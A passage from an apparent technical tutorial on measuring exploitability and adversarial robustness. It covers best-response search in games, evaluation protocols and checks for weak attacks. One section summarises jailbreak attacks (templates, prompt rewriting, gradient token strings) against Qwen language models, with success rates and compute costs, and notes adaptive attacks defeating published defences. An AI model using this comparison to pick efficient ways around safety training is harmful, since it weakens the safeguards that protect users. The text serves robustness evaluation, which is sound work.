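Sampling can push an estimate slightly above the true value. With payoffs between −1 and 1, an average over 100,000 games has a standard error of at most about 0.003. Picking the highest of several estimates adds a small upward bias, which evaluators can remove by scoring the selected attacker only on new games.

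Lower bounds can also mislead when used to compare players. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained opponents to exploit saved versions of Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In the three-player game, the opponent's reward fell to about 0.25 units per round against later versions of Solly. Solly probably improved, but the reward would also have fallen if the search for an exploiting opponent had worked less well against the later versions.

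### Learning a best response

Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, developed a general search for best responses called ISMCTS-BR, short for information-set Monte Carlo tree search best response. It freezes the player under evaluation and trains a neural network to beat it, with the help of a search before each move:

1. Calculate how likely each possible hidden state is, such as the frozen player's cards, and draw one at random.
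2. Simulate the game from there. The frozen player follows its own strategy, and the attacker favours moves that the network rates highly or that it has rarely tried.
3. At a new position, use the network's estimate of the final result to update the scores of the moves that led there.
4. After many simulations, choose a move according to how often the search tried each one.

The network then learns to predict the search's choices and the final results, so later searches begin with better guesses.

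The first step uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the frozen player is equally likely to hold a king or a queen, always raises with a king and raises half the time with a queen. After a raise, it holds a king with probability 2/3. An earlier version of this search didn't use these probabilities, so it wouldn't converge to an exact best response even with unlimited simulations.

Timbers and colleagues tested ISMCTS-BR on strategies whose exact exploitability they knew. In seven small games, it found between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exploitability of strategies produced by ten rounds of CFR+, a faster variant of CFR. Against random play in two-player limit Texas hold'em, it found about 90%, compared with 65% for local best response, an older poker method that looks only a few moves ahead. High percentages are harder to reach near equilibrium, where exploitability is small. An error of 0.01 is 1% of an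 exploitability of 1, but half of an exploitability of 0.02.

In large games, a search can fall far short of the best response. Earlier researchers used local best response against Slumbot, a strong program for no-limit Texas hold'em. With 56 bet sizes, the search won 763 thousandths of a big blind per hand. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750. When the researchers forced the search to check or call through the first two betting rounds, it won 3,763. Removing options can't help an exact best response, so the unrestricted search was at least 3,000 short of one. ISMCTS-BR, without the restriction, won 1,259 against a reconstruction of Slumbot, about a third of what the restricted search won against the original.

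In Go, Timbers and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by self-play. The weaker version won only 23% of its games against the stronger one. The attacker, ISMCTS-BR, won about 40% of games against the stronger version and about 20% against the weaker one, so the weaker one seemed less exploitable. They then trained the attacker in stages, starting against AlphaZero with one search simulation per move and ending with 800, and its win rate rose to around 90%.

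Playing strength and exploitability are different things, but the original searches missed so much that the difference between 20% and 40% is weak evidence about which version was more robust. The searches may have worked better on one version than on the other.

### Ten searches and a warning flag

*NashDreamer*, which trains players partly inside a learned model of the game, offers a protocol that other researchers could easily copy. Its two largest test games, 13-card Goofspiel and Battleship on a five-by-five board, are too big for exact evaluation. The protocol has four steps:

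1. Freeze both players' strategies.
2. For each side, train ten opponents with PPO from different random seeds, for 3,000 gradient steps each.
3. Play 100,000 games with each opponent and keep the highest average payoff.
4. Add the results for the two sides.

Each gradient step uses 64 games, so one search takes 192,000 games, a tenth as many as the longest training run in the real game. All twenty searches together take twice as many games as that run.

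Keeping the highest payoff from the ten searches, instead of the average, noticeably raises the estimated gap. At the end of training in Goofspiel, the highest payoff gave a gap of 0.356 for R-NaD and 0.168 for R-NaD with the learned model, while the average would have given 0.279 and 0.093. Neither version of R-NaD had a clear advantage in direct matches. The estimates are comparable only with others made at the same budget.

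The protocol also flags searches that have clearly failed. Let u(p,q) be the payoff to p when the frozen strategies p and q play each other. An attacker could earn this much against q by copying p, so a search whose attacker earns less has missed a strategy that was already available. No published estimate triggered the flag when the researchers kept the best of ten searches. When they averaged the searches, the estimate of 0.093 triggered it because the average opponent fell short in two of the ten training runs.

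If the attacker's search falls short of the best attack by $e_a$, the flag appears only when

$$e_a > \max_a u(a,q) - u(p,q)$$

The right side is how much more the best attack would earn than p. Near equilibrium this difference is small, so the flag catches even small search errors. If the difference is 0.5, however, a search can fall 0.49 short of the best attack without triggering the flag. The flag would also miss the earlier stall in which both players choose rock and neither search can find paper, because the searches and the frozen players all earn 0. Evaluators can make the test stricter by comparing the search with every saved attacker, not only with p.

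Ten seeds of one algorithm may also all miss the same strategy. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) used three learning algorithms and kept the best result. The two weaker ones reached at least 94% of the strongest one's value, and further training changed the results by less than 1%. Agreement between different algorithms is better evidence than agreement between seeds, though all three could still miss the same strategy.

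### Testing the search on a known weakness

Evaluators can also test the search on a problem whose answer they know. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (Naboulsi, 2026) studied programs that bid in company takeovers. Naboulsi calibrated a learned best response against exact exploitability in auctions small enough to solve, then used it in one too large to solve and reported that result only as a lower bound. This caution is justified because good responses may be harder to find in the larger auction.

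For image classifiers, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, plant a weakness and check whether the attack finds it. For each test image, they take these steps:

1. Keep the whole classifier except its last layer.
2. Sample some altered images close to the original and others at the edge of the permitted changes.
3. Train a new last layer that separates the two groups perfectly. Every sampled image at the edge is now a successful attack.
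4. Run the original attack on this modified classifier.

If the attack doesn't find the planted weakness, it is too weak to support a claim of robustness. Zimmermann and colleagues also try random changes, using about as many attempts as the attack makes, to check that the weakness isn't trivial to find.

The original attacks failed this test for eleven of thirteen published defences. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven with stronger attacks, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. A failed test shows that a defence's evaluation provides little evidence of robustness, but it doesn't prove that the defence is weak. Passing is also limited evidence, since a real weakness may be harder to find than a planted one.

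### Counting the attacker's computation

Exploitability doesn't measure how hard an attack is to find. In Leduc poker, a player who always folds has an exploitability of 1, and a strategy from seven iterations of CFR+ has 1.01, but the second was much harder for ISMCTS-BR to exploit.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure this difficulty for language models by counting arithmetic operations. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL operations, and computing gradients takes about 4NL more. The total includes the target model, any model that writes attacks and the model that judges the answers. Ehghaghi and colleagues raise the attacker's limit from zero to ten queries and plot the share of harmful requests that succeed against the average number of operations used.

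They compared three attacks. The template attack disguises a request with one of eight known templates. The rewriting attack has another language model revise the prompt after each refusal. The gradient attack adds a string of tokens to the request and repeatedly improves the string, testing 128 candidates at each step. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded within ten queries, then the computation (in trillions of operations) at which half succeeded.

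| Target model | Templates | Rewriting | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 99% / 8.2 | 99% / 15.5 | 99% / 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 94% / 22.8 | 97% / 38.9 | 73% / 399.7 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 86% / 21.2 | 98% / 31.3 | 36% / never |
| Qwen3, 4B, extra safety training | 83% / 24.5 | 75% / 44.8 | 67% / 189.0 |

Against the 7B model, rewriting succeeds slightly more often than templates within ten queries, but templates reach a 50% success rate with about 40% less computation. Templates are therefore the better choice for an attacker with little computation. The gradient attack needs 20 times as much computation against the larger Qwen2.5 model as against the smaller one, while templates need only 2.8 times as much.

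The effect of extra safety training depends on the attack and the attacker's compute budget. Against the rewriting attack, the safety-trained Qwen3 model is less robust than the original at small budgets but more robust at larger ones. Against the gradient attack, it is less robust at every budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that its training covered natural-language attacks but not the odd strings that gradient search produces.

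The absolute numbers call for caution because, by the paper's own formula, one judgement by its 8-billion-parameter judge on 2,000 tokens takes about 32 trillion operations, more than several of the totals in the table. This discrepancy matters less when comparing models under the same attack. The method also leaves out the work people did to invent the templates, whereas the gradient attack searches again for each request. In Go, finding attacks took most of the computation, so leaving out discovery could greatly understate the effort the first attacker needed to break a defender.

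Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't adapt their attacks to particular defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted theirs to twelve published language-model defences. Their attack success rates were above 90% against most of the defences, although the rates originally reported for most were near zero.

### Checks and the failures they catch

Different checks catch different failures:

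| Check | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Use a stronger attack than the one in training | It succeeds far more often | The defender resists only the training attack, as in the collapsed image classifiers |
| Keep doubling the search budget | Success keeps rising | The original search stopped too early |
| Restart the search from new points | Results differ widely | Some searches get stuck |
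| Train attackers outside the loop | They beat the loop's own attacker | The loop's attacker has become too narrow or too weak |
| Play every saved attacker against every saved defender | Old attackers start winning again | Training is cycling |

A curve that stays flat for several doublings can still rise later. Suppose half of all harmful requests have a 50% chance of succeeding on each attempt, and the rest have a 0.1% chance. After 8 attempts per request, 50.2% of requests have succeeded, and after 16, 50.8%. An evaluator might stop there, but after 1,000 attempts the figure would be about 82%. Training an attacker for longer can also raise its success rate suddenly, as it did for the original ring attacker in Go.

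Enlarging the set of permitted attacks can also expose a weak search. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends checking that attacks succeed more often when they are allowed larger changes to the input. If success falls, the search is weak, as it was against Slumbot.

Restarting the search for an attack helps if the search fails partly by chance. If each search has a 20% chance of finding the best attack, ten independent searches will all miss it about 11% of the time. Restarts are less useful if every search begins from the same trained attacker, since each may only refine that attacker's existing strategy, and they don't help at all if the algorithm can't find the attack from any starting point.

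Attackers from outside the training loop can reveal a failure even when they have less access to the defender. Attacks computed on a different network did this for Tramèr and colleagues' ImageNet classifier. An attacker with full access can always use any attack that works with less access, so if it does worse than a less privileged attacker, that is a sign that its search has failed.

### Reading a cross-play table

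The following numbers are invented attacker win rates, in percent. In each of three training runs, attacker A1 trains against the original defender D0, then defender D1 trains to resist A1, A2 trains against D1, and so on. The outside attacker trains separately against each defender, with a larger budget.

| Run | Attacker | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | A1 | 90 | 5 | 50 | 90 |
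| | A2 | 50 | 90 | 5 | 50 |
| | A3 | 5 | 50 | 90 | 5 |
| | Outside | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Stalling | A1 | 90 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| | A2 | 92 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| | A3 | 92 | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| | Outside | 95 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Progress | A1 | 90 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| | A2 | 95 | 70 | 6 | 4 |
| | A3 | 97 | 80 | 45 | 5 |
| | Outside | 98 | 82 | 50 | 20 |

In the cycling run, D1 beats A1, but D3 loses to A1 as badly as D0 did. The pattern is the same as in rock-paper-scissors, with D0 to D3 as rock, scissors, paper and rock again. A developer who tested each defender only against the attacker it had just trained on would see 5% every time.

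In the other two runs, defenders keep beating old attackers, but the runs differ in how often each new attacker beats the defender it trained on. Those win rates are 90%, 10% and 9% in the stalling run, and 90%, 70% and 45% in the progress run. The stalling run's last defender is the weaker one despite the lower win rates, since the outside attacker still wins 85% of games against it, compared with 20% against the last defender in the progress run. The stalling run's win rates fell because A2 and A3 had stopped finding attacks that existed.

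Defenders can also keep improving against old attackers without becoming less exploitable. Every old attacker would then lose, but each new one would still win about 90% of games against the defender it trained on. This happens in the bigger-number game until its last round.

Filling in such a table takes little computation compared with training. Nine rounds produce nine attackers and ten defenders, or 90 pairs, and 1,000 games per pair give each win rate a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. The outside attacker takes most of the computation. Its win rate is a lower bound on what the best possible attacker could achieve, so a better search might find one that beats D3 more than 20% of the time.
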